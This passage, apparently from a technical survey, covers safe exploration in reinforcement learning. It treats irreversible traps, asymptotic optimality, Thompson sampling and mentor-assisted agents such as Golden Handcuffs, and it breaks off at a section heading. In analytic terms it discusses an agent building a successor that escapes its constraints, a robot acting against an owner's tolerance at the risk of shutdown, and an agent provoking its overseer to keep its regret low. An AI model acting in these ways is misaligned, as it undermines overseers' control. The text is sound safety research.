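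Counting poor decisions instead of lost reward can hide the harm done by an irreversible mistake. Once the robot is at the bottom of the shaft, every action is equally worthless, so only the fall counts as a mistake. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could score well on this measure by destroying itself at the first opportunity.

### Environments that never repeat

A second difficulty in real environments is that UCRL2 and PSRL learn by returning to states they have already visited, which many tasks make impossible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of a chatbot talking to a person who never returns to an earlier state as the conversation goes on.

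Researchers who study this case let the next observation and reward depend on everything that has happened so far, which covers the owner who tolerates one push on the door but not five. They usually require only that the environment be computable, meaning that some program could calculate its probabilities. This class of environments is too large for the regret bounds above, so they ask whether the agent eventually behaves well.

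Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, give two versions of this standard. Both use discounted value, a weighted average of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. After t steps, let

gap(t) = value of the best policy from here − value of the agent's policy from here.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if gap(t) shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of gap(1), …, gap(t) shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps it spends on them shrinks to zero. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and the other 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes only 20 such pulls in the first million steps, so it is weakly optimal in this environment, but gap(t) does not converge to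 zero.

Both versions compare policies only from the agent's current situation onward. A robot at the bottom of the shaft therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

Even this lenient standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent with a deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment, under any computable discounting. In their proof, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches. They then construct a second environment, identical except that one more long stretch of "down" leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent never discovers this reward because it no longer chooses "down" for long enough.

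Random exploration avoids this problem. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores only about 14 times in its first million steps, but it never stops exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to build Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They prove that Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, provided it does not become ever more far-sighted. Inq is a theoretical ideal, since it must consider every computable environment at once.

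### What optimism and posterior sampling achieve

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent starts from a list of candidate environments. It picks the one that promises the most, follows the best policy for it, and switches only when the data contradict it. If the list is finite, the environments are deterministic and the true one is on the list, the agent acts optimally from some step onwards. The number of steps at which it falls short by more than ε is at most

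(M − 1) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ),

where M is the number of candidates and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step ahead relative to one now. With 1,000 candidates, γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1 (out of a maximum value of 10), that is about 46,000 steps. With the two doors, M is 2 and the bound is 46. The robot can meet it from the bottom of the shaft.

In random environments, the agent drops a candidate once the data are much less likely under that candidate than under the best-fitting one. If the list of candidates is finite, the agent's gap then shrinks to zero with a probability that the designer can set close to 1. If the list is infinite, the agent adds candidates gradually. Sunehag and Hutter show that this agent is weakly optimal when the environments are deterministic, but they leave the random case open.

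*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general result for posterior sampling. The agent keeps each sampled environment until most of the discounted future has passed. The prior can cover any finite or infinite list of environments that includes the true one. Under these conditions, the expected value of gap(t) shrinks to zero, which is called asymptotic optimality in mean.

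The proof uses the fact that the true environment's posterior probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps sampling it. Any other environment that keeps a share of the posterior must behave like the true one under the policies the agent follows. The best policy for a sampled environment is therefore increasingly likely to be nearly the best in the true one.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, the agent can earn 0.5 per step, but a path to a higher reward might open at some unknown future step. The agent never stops testing the path, because it might have opened since the last test. If γ is 0.9, the value of its policy halfway through each failed test is at least 0.045 below the best value.

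Leike and colleagues need a recoverability assumption to get from this result to low regret. Suppose one agent follows the best policy for t steps while another follows the worst, and then both follow the best. The assumption is that the difference between their expected values from that point shrinks to zero as t grows. The two-door example violates it because the difference stays at 1.

The assumption is hard to satisfy even without traps. Suppose nobody resets the original cleaning robot and γ is 0.9. Being in the kitchen is worth 1, while being in the hallway is worth 0.82, because the door still has to open. The 0.18 difference never shrinks, so the floor doesn't count as recoverable. The difference is only 0.02 when γ is 0.99. Leike and colleagues therefore use a way of discounting that makes the agent look further ahead as it ages, though not in proportion to its age. Under these conditions,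 the regret per step of Thompson sampling shrinks to zero. They give no rate, so a designer can't tell from the theorem how long this takes.

### An agent that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal is dangerous. They assume that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment and that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum.

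The theorem is that, for a strongly optimal agent, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or permanently unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

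Suppose the robot keeps passing a staircase, and each time it drives off the top step it has a 1 percent chance of being wrecked. It drives off twice, earns nothing, and never does it again. Nothing it has seen rules out a second world that matches the real one exactly until the third attempt, after which the robot earns 1 per step forever. In that world, every time the robot reaches the top of the stairs, the best policy is worth the maximum and the robot's own policy is worth less. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal in that world.

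The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal robot must keep driving off the step. The chance that it has been wrecked is 63 percent after 100 attempts and above 99.99 percent after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans with several steps. The argument does not depend on the robot being destroyed, so it also applies to a broken glass or to shutdown by an overseer.

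They prove a slightly weaker theorem for weakly optimal agents, in which the opportunity may keep arising but not in a steady share of the steps. They report that the theorem also covers Thompson sampling, but this claim is less secure than the result for Inq. They class Thompson sampling as weakly optimal by citing the paper by Leike and colleagues, which leaves open whether it is.

The theorem sets no time by which the harm must occur, so a robot might be scrapped years before exploring the stairs damaged it. The proof also assumes that the imagined world is one in which the agent has to do well. UCRL2's model cannot represent a reward that first appears on the third attempt, so a UCRL2 agent could stop trying the stairs after enough harmless drops. It would still have to try them first, though, and the narrower model would not protect it if the first drop were fatal.

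### The agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value under its whole posterior. It explores only when the expected gain in later rewards outweighs the expected loss, including the risk of a trap. The best-known example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable environment. Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it eventually stops exploring.

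Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50 percent chance that it never gives 1 and a 25 percent chance that it does so from the start. With γ at 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from always taking action 0. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it never gives 1 is then 102/103. Another test is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. If action 1 starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent misses out on 0.5 per step from then on.

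How much such an agent explores depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a pessimistic enough prior can prevent exploration entirely. For any computable policy, such as "always clean the hallway", and a small number ε, they construct a "dogmatic" prior. It puts weight 1/(1 + ε) on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), goes to ordinary beliefs.

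With ε at 0.05, the robot is about 95 percent sure that pushing the door means ruin. Even if its ordinary beliefs assigned the kitchen the maximum reward, pushing would be worth at most 0.048, so it cleans the hallway, which is worth 0.2. Both parts of the prior predict the same results for cleaning, so no amount of cleaning changes their weights. The robot would break the rule only if it came to expect almost no reward from following it.

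Leike and Hutter note that this affects Bayes-optimal agents in general, including agents in bandits and MDPs. One exception is MDPs without traps, provided the agent looks further and further ahead. They regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy. Thompson sampling makes the robot test the door, which corrects the dogmatic belief if it is false, but the test is fatal if the belief is true.

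In the two-door example, suppose the robot gives 98 percent probability to both doors being fatal and 1 percent each to worlds A and B. A Bayes-optimal robot values each door at 0.01 per step, so it stays in the hallway, which is worth 0.2. An optimistic robot goes through a door at once, because worlds A and B are still in its confidence set. A posterior-sampling robot usually draws the world where both doors are fatal and stays in the hallway. But it draws again every episode, and nothing it sees in the hallway changes its probabilities, so it has a slightly better than even chance of going through a door within 35 draws.

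Thompson sampling may risk an irreversible mistake for very little gain. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one arm is known to give a reward slightly below 1, and an unknown one of the others gives 1. If the known arm gives 0.99 and there are 100 others, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the known arm, while Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others on average before it finds the best one. In the original example, the wrong arms give no reward. If they were traps, Thompson sampling's first pull would be fatal 99 times in 100, for a possible gain of 0.01 per step.

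### Is asymptotic optimality the wrong goal?

One reply to the destruction theorem is that asymptotic optimality was never a desirable goal. Leike and Hutter had already doubted that the weak version is a good standard, since an agent can meet it by steering into a trap. They add that BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent that explores in bursts, has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues themselves call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk isn't worth it. One of them gave up asymptotic optimality in this way as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough but never tested it.

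The reply is right about the goal, but the problem with the two methods remains. An optimistic robot walks up to the doors because of how it chooses actions, whatever standard its designer had in mind, and it can be destroyed on its first step. The two-door proof also doesn't assume an infinite future.

There is also no obvious replacement. Bayes-optimality is relative to a prior, and Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", some prior makes it nearly optimal. The safety of a Bayes-optimal agent therefore depends on the designer's choice of prior, and a mistake in the prior may never be discovered because the agent avoids the evidence that would expose it. In many settings that is still the better risk, because a designer can give a new prior to a robot that is stuck in a hallway but can't undo a fall down a lift shaft.

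Sunehag and Hutter suggest a compromise in which the agent first rules out every action that leads to disaster in some environment on its list, then chooses optimistically among the rest. This works if the list is short and some good action is safe in every environment on it. In the example of the two doors, the agent rules out both. If the list contains every computable environment, the agent rules out everything, because every action is fatal in at least one of them. The agent needs other evidence about which dangers are real, such as advice from a mentor who already knows the building.

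## Does asking a mentor for help make exploration safe?

An agent that can ask a mentor doesn't have to find out for itself which actions are fatal. If the cleaning robot's owner knows which of the two doors opens onto the lift shaft, the robot can let the owner choose a door and watch which one they take. Because the agent relies on the mentor for this information, it can be about as safe as the mentor but no safer. It is difficult to reach that level of safety without asking forever.

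### Multiplying the chances of survival

Ordinary regret adds up losses, which suits mistakes that an agent can make up for later. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead multiply payoffs across rounds. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do there. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

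An agent with a high average payoff can still be unsafe. If the payoff is the agent's chance of surviving each round, a payoff of 0.999 in every round gives it about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's. They want this difference to shrink to zero as runs get longer, while the agent asks for help in an ever smaller share of rounds.

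The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply them to new situations. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that reusing the mentor's answer from another situation adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Suppose the owner steered left around a table that stood 50 cm from the wall, and the table now stands at 52 cm. If the constant is 0.001 per centimetre, steering left again adds at most 0.002 to the risk, compared with doing what the owner would do now.

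Even with this assumption, asking doesn't always help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks shrinks toward zero as runs get longer, there are environments where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long run, although the mentor never would. They represent each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divide this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent work out which is safe in the others.

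With 10,000 sections and a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times has no answer in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. With the constant set to 1, a wrong guess adds a risk of one in 40,000 on average. The agent guesses wrong half the time, so its chance of surviving the run is about one in 77,000. Narrower sections wouldn't necessarily lower that chance, because local generalization also limits the harm a mistake can do. With a million sections, even an agent that always guessed wrong would have at least a 60 percent chance of surviving.

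### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes if it is given the right answer after every guess. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough when the situations the agent meets aren't too heavily concentrated in a small part of the possible range.

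For example, suppose the owner pushes a door only if its stiffness is below some threshold. An opponent who could set the stiffness exactly could keep fooling the robot by choosing values close to the threshold. If the stiffness instead varies at random over a range, the robot can estimate the threshold more and more closely.

The algorithm has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard learning method that gives each candidate policy a weight. In randomly chosen rounds, the agent asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weights of the policies whose actions differed from the mentor's. In other rounds, it draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and checks which action that policy would take. The draw resembles posterior sampling, except that the agent draws a guess about the mentor instead of the world.

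The second part checks whether the situation is familiar. The agent looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the recommended action. If there isn't one, or it is too different from the present situation, the agent asks the mentor. Hedge limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the check limits how much risk each departure can add. For example, a hundred departures that each add a risk of at most 0.0001 add at most 0.01 in total.

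When each situation is described by n numbers and the agent runs for T rounds, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, these expressions come to 0.01 and 100,000 when n is 1, and to about 0.52 and 720,000 when n is 10. The agent has to ask so often because the range of possible situations grows quickly with n. At intervals of 0.1, covering a unit square takes about a hundred answers, and covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes about ten billion.

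### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent could avoid every catastrophe by staying in the hallway. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to MDPs in which the agent must also earn reward. Some actions in these MDPs are irreversible, nobody resets the environment, and there may be infinitely many states. Regret is measured by comparing the total reward of two separate runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor takes the good door and the robot falls down the shaft, the robot's regret includes all the reward it loses afterwards, which asymptotic optimality would not count.

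The proof splits regret into two parts. One comes from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the other from choosing worse actions in the states the agent does reach. The first part is harder to limit, because one early action that differs from the mentor's can send the agent somewhere the mentor would never have gone.

The agent never uses payoffs, so the earlier guarantee holds simultaneously for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving to particular states. This shows that the agent's path stays close to the mentor's, and that its regret in the MDP over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on its total payoff shortfall. If that bound is 0.001 over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 1,000 in reward.

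Regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe the state. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 when n is 1 and 534,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem. The agent also learns only by imitation, so the method doesn't help it discover a better policy than the mentor's.

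### Delegating inside posterior sampling

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a way for an agent to learn from a mentor who is safe but not very good. She calls a mentor "sane" if, in every state, they avoid actions that destroy long-run value and take a long-run optimal action with more than some minimum probability. In a bandit, where nothing is irreversible, even a mentor who picks arms at random can be sane. Always leaving the choice to such a mentor would lead to high regret, so the agent has to learn when to act for itself.

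The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes the environment and the mentor's policy, and in each the mentor is sane. As in PSRL, the agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it over a fixed interval. Before each action, however, it checks that action against every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If any of them gives the mentor zero probability of taking the action in the current state, the agent delegates the choice to the mentor.

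Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about a door. Under the first, pushing it is best and the owner does so 10 percent of the time. Under the second, pushing it is fatal and the owner never does. The robot draws the first hypothesis and wants to push, but the second is still on its list, so it delegates to the owner. If the owner pushes the door, that rules out the second hypothesis, and the robot can push from then on. If the owner cleans the hallway instead, the first hypothesis becomes less likely. After 44 such choices in a row, its odds have fallen by a factor of about 100.

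The agent discards hypotheses once their probability is low enough. Otherwise, a very unlikely hypothesis could make it delegate for a long time. Kosoy's bounds include the small risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis.

Her bounds use a discount factor γ, so the agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The bound on regret, the share of reward the agent loses, scales as (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the bound on the number of delegations scales as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For a horizon of a million steps, these terms are about 0.03 and 32 before other factors. The regret bound for any single hypothesis also includes a factor of the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With ten hypotheses, that factor alone raises 0.03 to about 1, the most the agent could lose.

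This agent can eventually outperform its mentor because it can consistently choose an action that the mentor chooses only one time in ten. But the mentor must be sane in every state. The proof covers only finite sets of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon.

### Sampling to decide whether to ask

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the requirement of a finite list, so their agent can consider every computable environment, including those that never repeat. The agent adds environments to a set, starting with the most probable under its posterior, until the set holds more than a share β of the total probability. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across that set. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent would instead judge each policy by its best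 result.

Suppose the robot has three main theories about squeezing past the shelf of glasses, and cleaning the hallway is worth 0.2 in all of them.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Value of passing the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.1 |

With β at 0.95, the robot has to consider all three. Passing the shelf is worth 0.1 in the worst case, so the robot stays in the hallway. With β at 0.85, it considers only A and B, so it goes past the shelf.

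A pessimistic agent would never gather the evidence against theory C, which is why it needs a mentor. At each step, it draws one world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if

value of the sampled mentor in the sampled world > worst-case value of its own policy + a random positive number.

Suppose β is 0.95 and the random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the robot draws theory A and a mentor who goes past the shelf, the difference in value is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so it asks with probability 35 percent. If it draws theory C, it doesn't ask. Once the owner has gone past the shelf a few times without harm, theory C loses weight and the robot's own worst-case value rises, so it asks less often.

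Here Thompson sampling decides only whether the agent asks the mentor for help, so at worst a false draw can directly make it ask an unnecessary question or miss a useful one.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. The designer chooses a class of events that a computer can recognise within given limits. For any event in that class, the designer can set β high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never makes the event happen unless the mentor has already done so.

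The idea behind the proof is the staircase argument from the previous section in reverse. There, some possible world offered a great reward for one more attempt. Here, some possible world matches the real one until the event occurs and then gives no reward. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps that world in its set. (Real rewards must always be above zero, so that the imagined punishment is worse than anything the agent has known.)

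The theorem holds even if the designer never thinks of the event, so it can cover failures nobody anticipated. But the agent is intractable to compute, and the performance results don't establish how long the agent takes to become competent or to stop asking the mentor for help.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result with a simpler design. The title refers to pay and benefits so good that an employee won't risk leaving. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent that has always received ordinary rewards would therefore risk a large loss for little possible gain by trying anything new.

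If the agent gives probability q to receiving −L forever from now on, its expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1) × q.

With L at 1,000, a probability of only 0.1 percent reduces this value to about zero, and 0.2 percent reduces it to about −1. In either case, the robot would choose to clean the hallway for 0.2 per step, even if the new action would otherwise give the maximum reward.

The agent is a version of AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent from the previous section. At each step it does one of three things:

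1. If the highest value it expects from any policy is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
2. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, it picks one of its mentors at random, who takes control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. In all other cases, it takes the action with the highest expected value.

The random periods of mentor control, or rollouts, can also interrupt the first case. They show the agent good strategies that it would be too cautious to try. They become rarer over time, but also longer, because some strategies yield rewards only after a while.

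Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor. Over T steps, the number of steps at which it does noticeably worse grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any small positive ε. They compare the agent with the mentors starting from the agent's current situation, so a fall down the shaft wouldn't count against the agent here, as it would in the 2025 result by Plaut and colleagues. A separate safety theorem covers the agent's protection against the fall.

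The T^(2/3) rate applies only in very long runs. With L at 1,000, γ at 0.99, a single mentor and a prior weight of 2^(−20) on the true environment, the explicit bound gives no useful guarantee until about 2 × 10^23 steps. At step one million, a mentor rollout begins with probability 1 percent and lasts 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70 percent of the time. By step one trillion, that share has fallen to about 4 percent.

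### How often caution makes it hand over

Rollouts follow a schedule, but the agent also hands over whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. Over an unlimited run, the expected number of such steps is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment.

This limit exists because whenever the agent expects a terrible reward that doesn't come, it gives less probability to the world that predicted it. Summed over the whole run, the probability the agent gives to terrible rewards, with later ones counting for less, is on average at most ln(1/w)/(1 − γ). That probability must be at least 1/L at any step where the value falls to −1. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the bound.

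With L at 1,000, γ at 0.99 and w at 2^(−20), ln(1/w) is about 13.86, so the bound is 1,000 / 0.01 × 13.86, or about 1.39 million steps. At one step per second, the mentor would be in control for at most about 16 days in total, on top of the rollouts. The actual time could be much shorter.

A weight of 2^(−20) belongs to an environment that a 20-bit program can describe, and 20 bits are far too few to describe a real building. The bound grows in proportion to the number of bits. For an environment that takes a million bits (125 kilobytes) to describe, the bound is about 69 billion steps, or 2,200 years at the same pace.

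### Why the agent doesn't go first

The safety theorem concerns any event that a program can recognise from the record of what has happened so far. Let K be the length of the shortest such program, in bits. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy never triggers the event until a mentor has done so.

Suppose the event is the robot's first trip past the shelf. The prior includes a world that behaves exactly like the real one until that trip and then gives a reward of −L forever. A simple event takes only a few extra bits to describe, so this world's weight is at most about 2^(K + C) times smaller than the weight of ordinary worlds. No experience before the first trip can count against it. If L is large enough to make up for the lower weight, the expected value of taking the trip is −1 or less, so the agent either chooses a better action or hands over to a mentor.

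A mentor who goes past the shelf provides evidence that the trip is harmless. If L is only just large enough, the guarantee ends after this first example. If L is a thousand times larger than necessary, the event must have happened at least 36 times before the agent's own policy can trigger it.

This construction resembles Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which made an agent expect such a bad outcome from leaving the hallway that it never left and so never learned otherwise. Here, however, mentors can leave the hallway and show the agent what happens.

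The required size of L is a problem. An L of 1,000 protects only against events for which K + C is less than 10 bits, little more than one typed character. To cover an event with a K + C of 100 bits, L must be about 1.3 × 10^30. With γ and w as before, the bound on cautious handovers rises to about 1.8 × 10^33 steps. Each extra bit of K + C doubles both figures. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether designers can find a practical balance between performance and safety.

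### Limits of the handcuffs

Nobody can run the agent as defined, because its prior covers every computable environment, which makes its expected values uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen point to evidence that neural networks have some of this prior's bias toward simple explanations, and hope that existing training methods could approximate the agent. Their theorems wouldn't automatically apply to an approximation.

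The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If an outcome requires better performance than any mentor can achieve, the guarantee that stops the agent from causing a new disaster also stops it from achieving that outcome. With a large L, the agent would even hand control to a mentor at steps that stand out only because their number is easy to describe, such as the millionth. More adventurous mentors would give the agent more freedom, but someone would have to establish that those mentors are safe.

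The theorem doesn't assume that the mentors are good. If a mentor drives the robot into the shelf, the guarantee still holds. A careful mentor may also take over in a situation that they would never have got into themselves. An owner who always walks around the shelf may not know how to free a robot that is wedged behind it. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they have to deal with the results of other policies' actions.

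Finally, the agent might build a successor without its own constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Building a successor could count as a new event, but the theorem covers it only if a short enough program can recognise it.

### What predictability rests on

Once a mentor does the exploring, an observer can predict more about what the agent won't do than about what it will do. The Golden Handcuffs agent won't be the first to cause a simple event, and Kosoy's agent won't take an action by itself unless the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. The mentor's behaviour largely determines which actions these limits permit. If the owner sometimes carries glasses through the kitchen and sometimes kicks the door open, the robot may learn to do either.

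The agent's own choices can still be hard to foresee. Between rollouts, the Golden Handcuffs agent makes no random draws if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, so its data determine its next action, but no observer can do the calculation. Plaut and colleagues' agents are easier to check, because an observer can list the mentor's past answers and see which situation is closest to the present one. Their behaviour can still vary between runs, because they ask at random times and draw their policies at random.

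An apparently simpler alternative is for a human supervisor to watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and Hutter argue that the supervisor may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. A mentor only needs to know one safe thing to do. This is a good reason to prefer asking to blocking when the danger is unfamiliar, provided the agent asks before it creates a situation the mentor can't handle.

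The remaining difficulty is that the agent is supposed to ask for help less and less often, even though the mentor's policy may change. The agents of Plaut and colleagues and of Kosoy rely on that policy staying the same. If the owner buys a fragile carpet and starts avoiding a route they used to take, the robot's old records still show that the route is safe. A robot that has been running longer may also take longer to ask again.

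## What does each method do when it cannot tell how its overseers will react?

Both methods treat an overseer's reaction like any other unknown part of the environment. An optimistic agent acts as if the overseer will react in the most favourable plausible way, while an agent using posterior sampling draws a possible reaction at random from its posterior and acts as if that one were true. Neither agent considers how much it would lose if its guess were wrong, which matters most when an overseer can end the run.

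### A shortcut through the study

In an illustrative example, a cleaning robot chooses in each episode between its usual route, which earns 0.5, and a shortcut through its owner's study. The robot believes there is a 10 percent chance that its owner tolerates the shortcut, in which case the shortcut earns 1 per episode. Otherwise the shortcut earns 0 and the owner switches the robot off for good. The robot cannot learn which kind of owner it has by taking the usual route.

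An optimistic robot takes the shortcut in the first episode because the owner might be tolerant, which would make the shortcut the better route. Its expected reward over 100 episodes is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

A posterior-sampling robot draws a tolerant owner one time in ten. Its probabilities don't change while it keeps to the usual route, so it has a 10 percent chance of trying the shortcut in each episode until it first does so. The chance that it has tried the shortcut by episode 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Its expected reward over 100 episodes is 13.6. On average, it first completes nine episodes on the usual route. These earn 4.5 but leave nine fewer episodes for the shortcut, which would have added an expected 0.9.

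A Bayes-optimal robot compares 0.1 per remaining episode for the shortcut with 0.5 for the usual route, so it never takes the shortcut and earns 50.

Posterior sampling therefore delays the shutdown without making it much less likely. Over 100 episodes, the owner switches off the optimistic robot in about 90 percent of cases, and the posterior-sampling robot about as often. An observer can at least foresee when the optimistic robot will take the risk.

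The two methods differ more when the owner is very unlikely to be tolerant. If the probability is one in a thousand, the optimistic robot still takes the shortcut at once, as long as its confidence set includes a tolerant owner. The posterior-sampling robot has only about a 10 percent chance of taking it within 100 episodes, and a 63 percent chance within 1,000.

The Bayes-optimal robot's restraint depends on its prior. If the robot thought its owner was 60 percent likely to be tolerant, the shortcut would be worth 60 over 100 episodes, so the robot would try it immediately. If that probability was right, the owner would shut the robot down in 40 percent of cases.

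### When a refusal is temporary

Suppose instead that an intolerant owner switches the robot off only until the next episode. With n episodes left, trying the shortcut at once is worth

0.1 × n + 0.9 × 0.5 × (n − 1) = 0.55n − 0.45,

because the robot goes back to the usual route after a refusal. This is more than 0.5n, the value of never trying, when n is greater than 9. The expected rewards over 100 episodes are now nearly the same for all three robots.

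| Robot | Refusal is permanent | Refusal costs one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 10 | 54.6 |
| Posterior-sampling | 13.6 | 54.1 |
| Bayes-optimal | 50 | 54.6 |

If a refusal suspends the robot for c episodes, trying at once is worthwhile when more than 9c episodes remain. With 100 episodes left, the robot should accept the risk of an 11-episode suspension but not a 12-episode one. Optimism and posterior sampling take the risk in either case. An owner who plans to use either method can therefore greatly reduce the episodes lost to exploration by keeping first suspensions short or, as discussed earlier, by letting the robot ask before it tries.

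### Overseers who remember

People's reactions also depend on what has happened before. Suppose the owner tolerates the shortcut four times, then switches the robot off permanently the fifth time. A robot that assumes its owner is either always tolerant or always intolerant takes the first success as proof of tolerance and keeps using the shortcut. It earns 4 over 100 episodes, while the usual route would have earned 50.

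The regret used in many bandit problems doesn't count this loss, because it compares the agent's reward with what another action would have earned in the same rounds, given everything the agent had already done. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that this comparison loses much of its meaning when the other party reacts. The paper proposes policy regret, which compares the agent's reward with what it would have earned if it had behaved differently from the start.

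Write r₃(a₁, a₂, a₃) for the reward in round 3 after actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, and similarly for other rounds. With rewards in place of the losses that Arora and colleagues use, the two measures are

ordinary regret = best total of r₁(y) + r₂(a₁, y) + r₃(a₁, a₂, y) + … − the agent's total

policy regret = best total of r₁(y) + r₂(y, y) + r₃(y, y, y) + … − the agent's total

where "best" means the highest value for any single action y.

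For the robot that uses up its owner's patience, ordinary regret is calculated as if the usual route earned 0.5 in each of the first five episodes and nothing afterwards, because the robot is off by then. That totals 2.5, less than the 4 the robot earned. The shortcut also totals 4, so ordinary regret is zero. Policy regret is 50 − 4 = 46.

An agent could even keep its ordinary regret low by provoking its overseer. If some action always makes the overseer withhold all reward in the next round, an agent that repeats it has almost no regret, because no other action would have earned anything either. Arora and colleagues say that such an algorithm only learns "how to make its competitors look bad".

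The regret bounds for MDPs avoid this problem if the agent's states record everything that affects the overseer's reaction, but that can require many states. If the overseer remembers the last ten choices between two actions, the agent needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of each ordinary state.

### What an agent can learn about such an overseer

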